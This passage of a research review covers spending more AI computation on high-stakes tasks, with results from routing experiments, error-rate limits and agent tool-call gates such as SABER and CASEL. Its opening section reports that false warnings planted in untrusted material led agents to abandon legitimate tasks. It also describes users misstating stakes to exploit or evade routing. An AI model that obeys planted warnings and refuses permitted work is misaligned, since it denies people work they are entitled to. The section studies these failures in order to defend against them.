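| GPT-5.4 | 95% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 14% |

The experiment had only seven tasks, and only DeepSeek's difference is statistically significant. In a second set of document-publishing tasks, DeepSeek showed no difference, and Gemini stopped slightly more often when given the facts than when given the warnings. The warnings also told the agents outright not to proceed, whereas agents given the facts had to work that out. So the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of alarming words, but it shows that an agent can have the relevant facts and still fail to act on them.

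False warnings can stop agents from doing legitimate work. Xiao put fabricated warnings in untrusted material for 51 tasks that the agents should have completed. Under the ordinary prompt, Gemini completed the normal version but failed the version with the false warning in 10% of tasks. That rate rose to 86% when the prompt told it to put caution first. The same change in prompt raised the rate from 22% to 65% for DeepSeek and from 28% to 41% for GPT-5.4.

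A system that uses more compute on high-stakes requests would give people similar ways to exploit it. Users might exaggerate the stakes to get better answers, and a third party might do so to run up a company's bill. At the earlier prices, treating a $1 task as a $1,000 one wastes about 14 cents, or $14,000 over 100,000 requests. With a fixed budget, exaggerated requests would also take compute away from tasks that need it. Someone who wants to avoid scrutiny might instead understate the stakes, for example by describing a large payment as a routine test. A single success could cost far more than the tokens wasted on exaggerated requests.

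Checking claims against trusted records can help. Xiao labelled information by how trustworthy its source was and told agents to look for confirmation before obeying a warning. In 15 document tasks with false warnings, this raised Gemini's completion rate from 13% under the cautious prompt to 100%, and GPT-5.4's from 33% to 73%. Such checks can't help when an attacker can alter the trusted records.

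A developer could apply the same principle to stakes by setting a minimum estimate for each tool and deployment. The wording of a request could then raise the estimate, up to a spending limit for each user, but never lower it below that minimum.

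## Experiments that give more computation to costlier tasks

Estimating the stakes of a task is useful only if acting on the estimate reduces damage. He et al. tested whether it does by giving a limited amount of extra computation to the software issues their predictor rated most serious, then comparing the results with those from other ways of choosing issues.

### The routing experiment

For the main experiment, He and colleagues used public records of which of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite each of 16 systems had solved, so they needed no new model runs. The four systems that had solved the fewest issues formed the cheap tier, and the four that had solved the most formed the premium tier. They defined an issue's chance of success in a tier as the share of that tier's four systems that had solved it. An upgrade therefore meant switching to a stronger system rather than having the same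 model think more.

Each method could upgrade 75 issues, a quarter of the total. The stakes-based method works like this:

1. Read each bug report and predict whether a failure would be of low, middle or high seriousness.
2. Convert the three classes to weights of 0, 1 and 2.
3. Sort the tasks by weight, with ties in random order.
4. Assign every task to the cheapest tier.
5. Go down the list, moving each task to the most expensive tier while the budget allows, then spend anything left over on the next tier down.

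The ranking leaves out the marginal gain, Δ, which He and colleagues couldn't predict. Ties also affect which issues get an upgrade, because the predictor rated 84 issues as high and only 75 could get one.

| How the method chose 75 issues | Success on the 44 most serious | Success on all 300 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured difficulty | 6.8% | 5.4% | 268.25 |
| At random (average of 1,000 draws) | 19.4% | 18.0% | 231.20 |
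| Difficulty predicted from the report | 29.0% | 18.1% | 224.00 |
| Seriousness predicted from the report | 51.1% | 18.4% | 209.75 |
| Reference labels for seriousness | 58.5% | 18.7% | 205.75 |
| Predicted seriousness × measured gain | 50.6% | 27.4% | 186.00 |

Routing by predicted seriousness greatly improved success on the most serious issues but hardly changed overall accuracy, because it did worse on the other 256 issues. Its success rate on those was about 13%, compared with 18% under random choice.

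### A baseline that could not win

He and colleagues' main result is a 21.8% cut in weighted loss compared with routing by measured difficulty, but that baseline could not have worked. They define an issue's difficulty as the share of the 16 systems that failed on it. All 16 systems failed on 76 of the issues, so those ranked as the hardest, and all 75 upgrades went to issues that even the premium systems couldn't solve. Routing by difficulty therefore gave the same result as making no upgrades, and all 1,000 random allocations did better.

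The stakes-based method cut the loss by about 9% compared with choosing at random, and by about 6% compared with choosing by predicted difficulty. The gain over random choice is unlikely to be due to chance, since 95% of the random allocations had losses between 224.0 and 238.2.

Without those 76 issues, the correlation between difficulty and gain weakened from −0.78 to −0.49, so harder issues still tended to gain less. Difficulty predicted from the report was a fairer comparison, but its correlation with gain was close to zero, so it was little better than random guessing at predicting where an upgrade would help.

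The size of the improvement also depends on the weights. Weights of 0, 1 and 2 imply that silently corrupting data is only twice as bad as a crash in a rare case. The improvement over random choice is 19% with weights of 0, 1 and 5, and 6% with weights of 1, 2 and 3. If serious failures outweighed everything else, it would approach 39%, the method's reduction in failures on the most serious issues.

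Knowing the gain as well would help, but less than the last row of the table suggests. That row uses the same results to choose the issues and to score the choice, so chance results inflate the apparent benefit. To correct this, He and colleagues chose issues using half of the systems in each tier and scored the choice with the other half. Combining the gain with reference labels then cut loss by 27.2% relative to measured difficulty, down from 33.8% before the correction. Reference labels alone cut it by 23.3%.

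### Repeats with other labels and tasks

The result is weaker when the predictor isn't the model that wrote the reference labels. With Claude Sonnet 4.5's predictions, success on the most serious issues was 36.9%. The weighted loss was 5% lower than with random choice and less than 2% lower than with predicted difficulty.

He and colleagues also repeated the comparison on 140 database issues from another collection, using results from 20 systems. Choosing issues by predicted seriousness beat random choice by only 3%, while choosing by the reference labels beat it by 11%. The budget covered 35 issues, but the predictor had rated the seriousness of 73 as high, so much of the choice was still random.

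With the stricter DeepSeek labels as the weights, the improvement over random choice was 4% on the original issues and zero on the database issues. DeepSeek had put most of the database issues in the highest class, and a method that favours serious tasks has little effect when nearly all of them are labelled serious.

Specifying the setting gave steadier results. He and colleagues used DeepSeek's and GPT-4o's ratings for the four settings, which ranged from a hobby project to an industrial control system. Routing by the ratings for the right setting beat random choice by 6% to 11% in every case.

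These are all the same team's tests, and no independent group appears to have repeated the experiment yet.

### More attempts instead of longer thinking

The premium tier used stronger systems, so the main experiment can't show whether one model should use more computation on serious tasks. He and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with a single Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent.

They first varied the model's thinking budget on 80 issues. At five increasing budgets from 1,024 to 16,000 tokens, its success rates were 10.0%, 6.4%, 10.0%, 15.0% and 10.0%. DeepSeek-R1 solved one issue with a limit of 4,096 tokens and seven with a limit of 24,000, but it solved none of the most serious issues at any limit. R1 often ran out of tokens before finishing, so some of its improvement may come from finishing more often.

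Repeated attempts worked much better, producing the rise from 14.2% to 37.0% described earlier. He and colleagues then compared ways of choosing which issues got eight attempts and which got one, keeping the total number of attempts the same. On 127 issues, the weighted loss was 102.00 when issues were chosen by measured difficulty, 91.92 when chosen at random and 83.00 when chosen by predicted seriousness. Choosing by predicted seriousness thus gave a loss 10% lower than random choice, similar to the result of the main experiment.

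The paper leaves some doubt about what counted as success. Its main text counts an issue as solved if any attempt passed its tests, but its appendix attributes the verdicts to language models acting as judges. Under a stricter judge, the advantage of predicted seriousness over measured difficulty fell from 18.6% to 8.7%.

For this agent, then, high stakes were a reason to make more attempts rather than to think longer. But more attempts need an accurate checker. If 14.2% of attempts are right, and a checker passes every right attempt and one in ten wrong ones, 38% of the attempts it passes will be wrong. Each further attempt also raises the chance that at least one wrong answer passes, so a high-stakes task needs a stricter checker as well as more attempts.

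A system with a checker can stop at the first attempt that passes and use the stakes to set the maximum number of attempts. He and colleagues allowed two attempts on issues with low predicted seriousness and eight on the others. With a perfect checker, this gave the same weighted loss as allowing eight attempts on every issue, but used 20% fewer attempts. When the checker was a language model without access to the correct fix, the method used 31% to 42% fewer attempts.

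These savings look better than they are. If the lowest class has a weight of 0, as in the main experiment, failures in it add nothing to the loss, so cutting those attempts appears harmless. A company that cares at all about typos in its documentation would count some loss from the additional failures.

### Why the gain is hard to predict

He and colleagues asked DeepSeek and GPT-4o to read each issue and forecast how likely a basic agent and a frontier agent were to solve it. The forecasts correlated moderately with each agent's success, at up to 0.39. But the difference between the two forecasts, which is the predicted gain, correlated with the real gain at only −0.07 to +0.05. A statistical model trained on the text of the issues did little better, at 0.11 to 0.13.

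Subtracting one forecast from the other may explain part of this. A forecaster that can distinguish easy issues from hard ones will raise or lower both forecasts together, so taking the difference cancels much of the useful information while keeping the errors. The measured gain is also noisy because it comes from four systems in each tier.

The outcome of a first attempt provides better evidence. When Claude's first attempt failed, the checker's score for it gave some indication of whether one of the next seven would succeed. For pairs of issues in which later attempts solved only one, the score ranked the two correctly 65% of the time.

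Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol*, found a similar limit on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. They had gpt-oss-120b answer each problem directly, then with self-correction, then with separate planner, executor and reviewer roles, and then with a group of deliberating agents. Average token use on their test problems rose from 18,200 for the direct answer to 622,100 for the group, and the success rate rose from 56.3% to 88.9%.

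After the model answered directly, its confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one 88% of the time. Its confidence was also useful for predicting whether any method that used more computation would help, but poor for predicting which one. Only 4.2% of problems needed the group deliberation, and the average precision in identifying them was 10%.

Yang and colleagues also built a simple gate that kept the direct answer when the model was confident beforehand and otherwise used self-correction. It solved 78.0% of the test problems with 45,000 tokens on average. Self-correction on every problem solved 78.5% with 47,600 tokens, so the gate saved only about 5% of the tokens.

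A router that predicts only the smaller model's errors can also choose badly, because the larger model sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one. *Signed Rescue Routing* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions. The larger model corrected the smaller one (a "rescue") on 12.4% of questions and spoiled a right answer on 5.3%. One router subtracted the predicted probability of a spoiled answer from that of a rescue, and it reached 67.6% accuracy when it sent a quarter of questions to the larger model. A router that predicted only the smaller model's errors reached 66.1%. These figures may be unreliable, because the paper's rescue rate for sending half of the questions implies more than twice as many rescues as the test contained. The point is still sound, and it matters more when stakes are high because a spoiled answer then does more harm.

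### Where difficulty is the better guide

The method from He and colleagues should work when some failures matter much more than others, extra computation helps, and a task's difficulty doesn't already show where extra computation helps. They tested this on three other kinds of task, with 150 questions of each: database queries (BIRD), calculations from financial reports (FinQA), and competition math problems (MATH). The overall success rates for SWE-bench Lite in the table can be calculated from the results above.

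| Tasks | Success, cheap to premium | Correlation of difficulty with gain | Best usable guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | about 5% to 56% | −0.78 | Seriousness |
| BIRD | 44.0% to 53.3% | +0.06 | None |
| FinQA | 66.2% to 64.2% | +0.01 | None |
| MATH | 65.3% to 82.3% | +0.26 | Difficulty |

On BIRD, only three of the 150 questions were in the highest class, so ranking by seriousness was almost random. When GPT-4o assigned the weights instead, it rated medical, toxicological and financial queries as higher-stakes, and routing by seriousness beat random choice by 4%. On FinQA, the premium model did slightly worse than the cheaper one, so no method of choosing which questions to upgrade could help much.

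On MATH, harder problems gained more from the stronger model, so difficulty was a good guide to when to use it. To find out when stakes would matter more than difficulty, He and colleagues assigned the problems invented stakes that were unrelated to difficulty and widened the gap between the highest and lowest stakes.

| Highest stakes as a multiple of the lowest | Change in loss from routing by stakes instead of difficulty |
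|---|---|
| 1 | 28.3% higher |
| 3 | 18.4% higher |
| 10 | 6.5% higher |
| 30 | 3.2% lower |
| 100 | 11.5% lower |
| 1,000 | 20.2% lower |

Allocating computation by stakes began to outperform allocating it by difficulty when the stakes of the tasks differed by a factor somewhere between ten and thirty. Even at a factor of thirty, allocating by stakes did better in only 62% of trials. Many real workloads have a wider range of stakes, such as that of a company agent that both edits documentation and moves money.

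He and colleagues also ran the system live on a stream of 300 FinQA and MATH questions, with declared stakes of $10,000, $1 million or $10 million. Compared with random choice, routing by difficulty cut the weighted loss by 32.7% and routing by stakes cut it by 18.8%. A fourth policy called the premium model only when the cheap model's answer failed a check. It cut the loss by 11.5% and used the premium model for 5.0% of questions, compared with 23.0% under random choice.

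They attribute difficulty's win to the link between difficulty and gain on MATH. That explanation is incomplete, because their earlier test had favoured stakes when the stakes differed by a factor of 1,000, as they did here. The live comparison was also uneven, because the stakes policy used the premium model for 19.3% of questions and the difficulty policy used it for 25.3%. With stakes this far apart, a few failures on $10 million questions could also decide the result of a single run.

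### When the budget is not fixed

Fixing the number of upgrades makes methods easy to compare, but a developer can often buy more. Upgrading every issue in the main experiment would have reduced the weighted loss to about 120, compared with 209.75 from upgrading 75 carefully chosen issues. If serious failures cost thousands of dollars and upgrades cost a few cents, developers have little reason to ration upgrades.

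In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) compared six models on difficult MATH questions, adding the price of each answer to the expected cost of a mistake. If delay costs nothing, reasoning models are the better choice once a mistake costs more than one cent. If each minute of delay costs $10, they become the better choice when a mistake costs about $10.

They also tested cascades, in which a small model answers first and passes doubtful questions to a large one. Using the large model alone was usually better, even when a mistake cost only ten cents. However, a cascade that began with Llama 3.1 405B beat the large model alone at error costs of up to $10,000. A cascade's performance depends heavily on whether the first model's uncertainty predicts its mistakes.

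Zellinger and Thomson estimate the cost of an error in medical diagnosis to show how a developer might set this value. They take an average malpractice payout of $500,000 and calculate that about one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a payout, which gives $333 per error. This covers only what the doctor's side pays. Including harm to patients who never sue would raise the figure, possibly by a lot.

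### Letting a tolerated error rate decide when to stop

A developer can also set how often the model may be wrong and let that limit determine how long it thinks. Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) developed such a method in *Conformal Thinking*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML under the title *Compute When Worth It*.

While the model reasons, a program repeatedly measures how confident the model would be if it had to answer immediately. Reasoning stops if confidence rises above an upper threshold or falls below a lower one. The lower threshold rises as the model uses more tokens, because a model that has thought for a long time without becoming more confident is probably facing a problem it can't solve, and more tokens would be wasted.

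The program sets the upper threshold using problems with known answers. For each candidate threshold, it finds the share of problems on which the model would have stopped confidently with a wrong answer, then adds a margin because the sample is small. Of the thresholds that stay within the tolerated rate, it picks the one that wastes the fewest tokens. In tests with Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, 50 problems were enough to keep this error rate within the limit on new problems. Without the margin, many runs exceeded the limit. An earlier version of *Compute When Worth It* reported that it cut reasoning by up to 52% on one benchmark, with accuracy close to that of full reasoning.

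The upper limit covers only answers the model gives when it stops confidently. Problems that use up the whole token budget can also end in wrong answers, so the total error rate may exceed the limit.

Stakes could determine the tolerated rate. In the exponential model from the section on decision theory, the best stopping point leaves an error rate of

$$\varepsilon = \frac{c}{\lambda L},$$

where c is the price of thinking, λ the rate at which it removes errors and L the cost of an error. If the stakes rise tenfold, the tolerated rate should fall to a tenth. The remaining chances of error in the earlier table, from 2% at $1 to 0.002% at $1,000, could therefore serve as the limits.

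Some harms can't sensibly be weighed against benefits. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, suggest setting a maximum probability for each kind of severe failure, such as a serious clinical error or a leak of sensitive data. A system must meet those limits before it weighs costs against benefits. They have not tested this framework on a working router.

A single limit on the error rate across all tasks would not protect the high-stakes ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tasks are high-stakes and the limit is 2% overall. The system could make all 20 permitted errors on the high-stakes tasks, an error rate of 20% on that group. A developer would need a separate limit for each level of stakes, which would bring its own calibration problems. Wang and colleagues used one limit for each dataset and left thresholds for individual problems to future work.

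Another option is to count only the serious errors. Joshi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies*, did this for chest X-rays, scoring each wrong decision from 2 to 10 and limiting how often the score reached 7 or more. Taking no action on a patient with pneumonia, for example, scored 10. An existing decision rule made serious errors in 4% of cases. To reduce this to 2%, their method sent 6% of cases for additional testing. The average score rose from 0.53 to 0.63 because unnecessary tests also add to the score, but testing everyone would have raised it to 3.42.

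They also used a tolerated error rate to decide which exam questions a small model should pass to a larger one that thinks before answering.

| Tolerated error rate | Questions sent to the thinking model | Computation per question (trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 25% | 57 |
| 30% | 48% | 93 |
| 25% | 78% | 138 |

The method used 12% to 19% less computation than sending questions at random, so the gain was partly predictable here. The predictor used the internal states of both models, which gave it an advantage over a forecast from the text alone. But the thinking model was wrong on 23.4% of questions, so this system could not meet a much stricter error limit however much computation it used.

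A system can still meet a stricter limit on wrong answers by withholding some of its answers. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, trained a model to solve problems within a fixed token budget, then withheld answers containing words to which the model had assigned low probability. An operator can change the tolerated rate of wrong answers by moving one cutoff, without retraining the model. On a difficult mathematics benchmark, a limit of 6.5% reduced wrong answers from 30.3% of problems to 5.8%, but also reduced correct answers from about 29% to 17%. The method controls which answers the model submits, not how long it thinks, so someone else has to handle the unanswered problems.

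A small test can't show that a system meets a very strict error limit. Confirming the 0.002% limit for a $1,000 error would take about 150,000 calibration problems, all answered correctly and all typical of the tasks the system will face.

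## Agents and products: extra care before consequential actions

In the routing experiments, each task had a single level of stakes, but an agent's task consists of many actions with different stakes. An agent that tidies a company's supplier records may open fifty files, where a mistake wastes a few seconds, and then delete some accounts, where a mistake may be permanent. If a developer sets a high effort level for the whole task because of the deletions, the agent also thinks hard about every file it opens.

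A program can instead inspect each tool call before it runs. By then the agent has named the tool and its inputs, so the program can check whether the agent is about to read a record or delete it, and how much money is involved. This is also the last chance for extra thought to prevent damage. In *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of agent designs, Xu (2026) says that low-risk actions can run with little deliberation, while high-risk ones should trigger more checking, more evidence-gathering or a person's approval.

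Judging each action separately can miss the cause of a harmful deletion, which may be a careless lookup several steps earlier. A check therefore has to cover the evidence behind an action as well as the action itself. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 656 cases to test this. Before refunding a duplicate charge, for example, an agent should find the charge, confirm that it is a duplicate and check the refund conditions. An agent that skips these steps may still issue a correct refund by luck, and a test based only on the outcome would count that as a success.

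### Steps that change something

The simplest rule is to add safeguards only to actions that change something, such as cancelling a booking or deleting a file. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied these actions in τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. They compared each run with a successful one and counted how many more or fewer actions of each type the agent took.

On airline tasks, each extra or missing state-changing action cut the odds of success by 87% to 96%, depending on the model. A 96% cut in the odds would lower an 80% chance of success to 14%. Each extra or missing lookup cut the odds by only 4% to 19%. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because τ-bench compares the final records with the correct ones, and an extra lookup leaves the records unchanged.

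State-changing actions made up only 14% to 18% of all steps. SABER, Cuadron and colleagues' system, focuses its main safeguards on these steps. Before each one, it reminds the agent of the relevant rules, and a second model describes the proposed action in plain language and asks the user to confirm it. SABER also summarises the conversation and keeps only the relevant parts, so that old confirmations don't crowd out the instructions.

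The table shows success rates on a version of the benchmark in which the team had corrected faulty answers and vague instructions.

| Model | Airline, without SABER | Airline, with SABER | Retail, without SABER | Retail, with SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 58.5% | 78.2% | 66.9% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 82.0% | 81.4% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1% | 80.3% | 82.3% | 81.0% |

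The weakest model gained the most. GPT-5's gain on airline tasks amounts to one or two tasks per run, since there are only 50. For Qwen on airline tasks, reminders alone and confirmations alone each added about 10 points, and the two together added about 20. On retail tasks, either one alone worked slightly better than the two together.

The confirmations probably helped more than they would in practice, because Claude Sonnet 4 played the customer, and a simulated customer reads every request and never gets tired. Cuadron and colleagues also didn't test the same safeguards on every step or on randomly chosen steps, so the results show that the safeguards help, but not how much of the benefit comes from choosing state-changing steps. The rule is coarse, because it treats a changed seat request like a cancelled ticket.

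### Steps where the agent is unsure

Another approach spends extra computation where the agent seems uncertain, regardless of the consequences. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) had an agent propose several candidate actions at every step on a website. If the proposals mostly agreed, the agent took the most common one. Otherwise, another call to the same model chose among them.

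On 165 web tasks, this gate reached a success rate of 47.9%, compared with 42.4% for always taking the most popular action and 42.8% for always using the arbiter. It also used the fewest tokens. The 47.9% came from the best of several cutoffs between agreement and disagreement, and the average across all cutoffs was 45.6%. On 300 tasks from live websites, the gate reached 32.0%, compared with 20.2% for the most popular action and 27.4% for the arbiter.

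One drawback of using the arbiter everywhere is that it sometimes overrules a nearly unanimous vote. Tasks succeeded 46.9% of the time when this never happened, 36.6% when it happened once, and 29.6% when it happened more than once. Such overrides may simply be more common on harder tasks, but the pattern is still a reason not to let a second model replace an action just because the stakes are high. It may be safer to let that model only stop the action or refer it to a person.

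An uncertainty gate can also miss dangerous actions. If all five proposals would delete the same wrong table, the gate lets the deletion go ahead because they agree, yet it calls the arbiter when proposals disagree about which search box to use.

### Six steps of one task

To see how the different signals direct effort, suppose an agent has to remove duplicate suppliers from a company's records and then pay the month's invoices. Let p be the chance that a step is wrong and L the harm if it is, on a scale from 0 to 1.

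| Step | p | L | p × L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search the company's rules on duplicate suppliers | 30% | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| 2. List suppliers that appear twice | 20% | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 3. Merge their records, keeping a log for undoing it | 15% | 0.50 | 0.075 |
| 4. Permanently delete the leftover accounts | 12% | 0.95 | 0.114 |
| 5. Send the approved payment file to the bank | 1% | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| 6. Post a summary in the team's chat | 5% | 0.05 | 0.003 |

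If the budget covers two steps, an uncertainty gate picks steps 1 and 2, where mistakes hardly matter. A consequence gate picks steps 4 and 5, although the agent almost never gets the payment file wrong. A gate that multiplies the two signals picks steps 3 and 4. A gate based on whether a step changes anything flags steps 3 to 6, two more than the budget covers.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, propose a system that multiplies these signals and then decides what kind of treatment each tool call needs. For each treatment it calculates

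$$s\,p\,L + k,$$

where s is the share of errors that the treatment leaves in place and k is its cost, including any demand on a person's time. It then picks the treatment with the lowest total. The values below follow from the paper's standard settings, with costs rounded and on the same scale as harm.

| Treatment | Share of errors left (s) | Cost (k) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the action directly | 100% | 0 |
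| Check it first | 42% | 0.02 |
| Try it in a sandbox, an isolated copy | 15% | 0.03 |
| Ask a person to approve it | 4% | 0.05 |

With these values, CASEL would try the merge in a sandbox, ask a person to approve the deletion, and run the other four steps directly. Those two precautions would reduce the task's expected harm by 80%. Asking a person about the two most consequential steps would reduce it by 55%, and checking the two most uncertain steps would reduce it by 4%.

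### How CASEL estimates and limits risk

CASEL uses five signals. The first is p, the agent's raw uncertainty score corrected with data from past actions. The second is L, which starts from a fixed severity for each tool and is adjusted for the number of records, the amount of money or the cost of undoing the action. The third is whether the action can be undone, which determines the available treatments. For example, an irreversible action can't go to the sandbox.

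The other two signals are an ambiguous user request, which leads CASEL to ask a question, and outdated evidence, which leads it to read the source again. CASEL can also decline to act.

Zhang and colleagues tested CASEL only in a simulation. Each of the 20 repetitions had 6,000 tasks of 20 actions each. The actions were 58% read-only, 28% reversible and 14% irreversible. A task counts as seriously harmful if at least one action with L of 0.45 or more goes wrong. The last five rules in the table used the same amount of computation, about half as much as checking every action.

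| Rule | Tasks with serious harm | Average harm per task | Tasks without any error | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.8% | 0.428 | 29.5% | 0% |
| Check every action | 15.5% | 0.180 | 58.8% | 0% |
| Most uncertain first | 14.8% | 0.184 | 48.8% | 6.9% |
| Most consequential first | 4.4% | 0.136 | 43.5% | 13.8% |
| Largest p × L first | 5.8% | 0.120 | 46.3% | 12.6% |
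| CASEL | 7.0% | 0.123 | 47.0% | 8.7% |
| CASEL with checks only | 15.5% | 0.194 | 46.6% | 0% |

CASEL halved serious harm compared with the uncertainty gate. Compared with ranking actions by p × L, it was no safer but sent about 30% fewer actions to a person. Most of its benefit came from matching the treatment to the action. When it could only check actions, not sandbox them or ask for approval, serious harm rose to 15.5%.

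A gate that considers consequences was bound to do well here, because the simulator gave it a noisy version of the number used to score harm. The values for each treatment's effectiveness are also assumptions. When Zhang and colleagues halved them all, serious harm under CASEL rose to 21.0%, against 24.3% for the uncertainty gate. CASEL still did better, but it lost most of its advantage. Zhang and colleagues plan tests on real agent benchmarks but have not yet run them.

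A limit on the total risk of a task raised serious harm to 11.8%, because the early steps exhausted the limit and CASEL then used its effort on low-risk actions near the end.

An operator can also limit the average harm from actions that run without any treatment. CASEL allows direct execution only if p × L is below a cutoff τ, and the operator picks the highest cutoff that satisfies

$$\hat{R}(\tau) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}} \le \varepsilon.$$

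Here R̂ is the average harm in past actions that would have run directly, n is the number of those actions, K is the number of cutoffs considered, and ε is the limit. The square root is a safety margin, and the limit holds with probability 1 − δ. This guarantee requires past records to be independent, so Zhang and colleagues use one action per task. It also requires future actions to resemble past ones.

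The margin was large, about 0.010 with 40,000 records and δ = 0.1, so the method could not guarantee a limit below 0.014, although the true average under that limit was 0.0035. Because the limit applies to an average, a limit of 0.014 would permit one error of the worst possible kind in every 71 direct actions. A company that can't tolerate even one such error should require approval for that type of action, whatever its estimated risk.

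### What the companies tell developers

As described earlier, the companies advise developers to set effort mostly by a task's complexity. Anthropic's guide for developers balances quality against speed and cost but doesn't mention the consequences of an error. The company comes closest to addressing stakes in its advice to users of the Claude app. *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* recommends maximum effort for the most difficult, "correctness-critical work", which leaves out easy tasks where an error would have serious consequences.

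Google recommends lower thinking levels for Gemini 3 and later models when a task doesn't need complex reasoning. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* gives business strategy and scanning code for vulnerabilities as examples of tasks for the high level, and extracting structured data as an example for the low level. Mistakes in strategy or vulnerability scanning can be expensive, but Google recommends the high level for these tasks because they are complex. By the same advice, copying drug doses from a form into a database would get the low level, even though an error could harm a patient.

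The companies describe automatic thinking in similar terms. According to Anthropic's mid-2026 guide *Steering thinking*, Claude weighs the complexity of a request and decides whether deeper reasoning would improve the answer. The guide doesn't say that Claude also considers the consequences of an error.

Another common recommendation is to use more effort only after testing whether it helps. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* advises developers to use its "xhigh" level only if their own evaluations show a clear benefit that justifies the cost and delay. This advice works for common failures, but as with the office tasks, an ordinary evaluation is too small to detect a benefit against rare, serious ones. Developers who follow it should therefore include many high-stakes cases in their tests and weight failures by severity.

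Developers can vary effort by step. Several recent Claude models accept a new effort level partway through a conversation without reprocessing the earlier text. A program could intercept a proposed deletion, raise the effort level and have the model reconsider. *Steering thinking* describes a similar method, in which the program adds instructions to think hard at planning steps and to answer directly at routine confirmations.

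However, an agent may consult people less when its effort level is raised. Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, explains that effort also determines how much Claude checks and how far it works before it returns to the user. At low effort, Claude is more likely to ask for information than to spend tokens finding it. A developer who raises the effort for a dangerous task should therefore also require approval at the dangerous step. Hallie recommends choosing effort as a general preference rather than task by task, which is nearly the opposite of matching it to the stakes.

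Anthropic's training material for users lists signs of too much effort. The model may do more than the user asked, or find the right answer and then reject it after further reasoning. Doing more than asked is especially risky for an agent that can delete things, as GLM-5.2's repository clean-up showed.

### Written rules and actual behaviour

Stakes are more prominent in the documents that describe how models should behave. In the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to take special care with potentially destructive actions, and says that waiting for a person's confirmation is generally most likely to be worthwhile just before such an action. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to err on the side of caution when they act as agents and the user's goals are unclear, and to minimise any irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. Neither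 company sets a numerical threshold for when the stakes call for more caution.

These instructions don't show how the models behave, and results on τ-bench suggest the two can differ. Its airline policy already told agents to cancel a booking only after checking that it was eligible and getting the customer's agreement, but Qwen still scored about 10 points higher when SABER enforced a confirmation from outside.

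A later benchmark for coding agents, also called *SABER* (2026), judges agents by the actions they take and the state they leave a project in. Its results show that agents need to do more than refuse unsafe requests. When a request is legitimate, an agent still has to plan safely, use only the access it needs and preserve files it shouldn't change. If a step must never run without approval, the developer should enforce the pause in code, because the model might not follow a written instruction.

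### Delay, needless questions and blocked work

Approvals take people's time. At CASEL's rate of 8.7%, a company that runs 1,000 tasks a day, with 20 actions each, would have to answer about 1,740 requests a day. At 30 seconds each, that is 14.5 hours of work. Ranking actions by p × L would produce 2,520 requests and 21 hours of work. At SABER's rate of roughly one step in six, there would be more than 3,000 requests.

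The agent also has to wait. If it reaches an approval step in the evening, it may sit idle until morning. Claude's constitution suggests ways to reduce this delay, such as asking a person a question while continuing with other work, or making a reversible choice.

Frequent approval requests can also make people careless. In the supplier example, the deletion is the riskiest step, yet the agent gets it right 88% of the time. A reviewer who approves every deletion without reading the request will usually be right, and will learn that reading makes little difference. Requiring approval for safer steps as well makes this worse.

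CASEL's simulation and SABER's simulated customers probably make frequent approvals look better than they are, because neither includes reviewers who become less attentive as they review more actions. In an invented example, 100 actions include two harmful ones. A reviewer who sees only the ten riskiest, including those two, and catches 90% of errors will stop 1.8 harmful actions on average. If the same reviewer sees all 100, becomes less attentive and catches only 40%, the average falls to 0.8.

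Blocking actions avoids the need for a reviewer but can prevent legitimate work. *POLAR* (2026) describes a gate that blocks tool calls the agent has no acceptable way to undo. With the gate, average results improved for four of the six airline agents tested. It is meant for small agents whose actions are mostly reversible. Cuadron and colleagues found that every successful run in their benchmarks needed at least one state-changing action. Some legitimate actions of this kind, such as sending a payment, can't be undone, so a gate that always blocked them would make the agent useless for that work.

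Making actions reversible can reduce all three downsides. If the company in the example kept deleted accounts recoverable for 30 days, the harm from a wrong deletion might fall from 0.95 to 0.2. The expected harm would then be 0.024, and under CASEL's formula the agent could delete the accounts without asking anyone.
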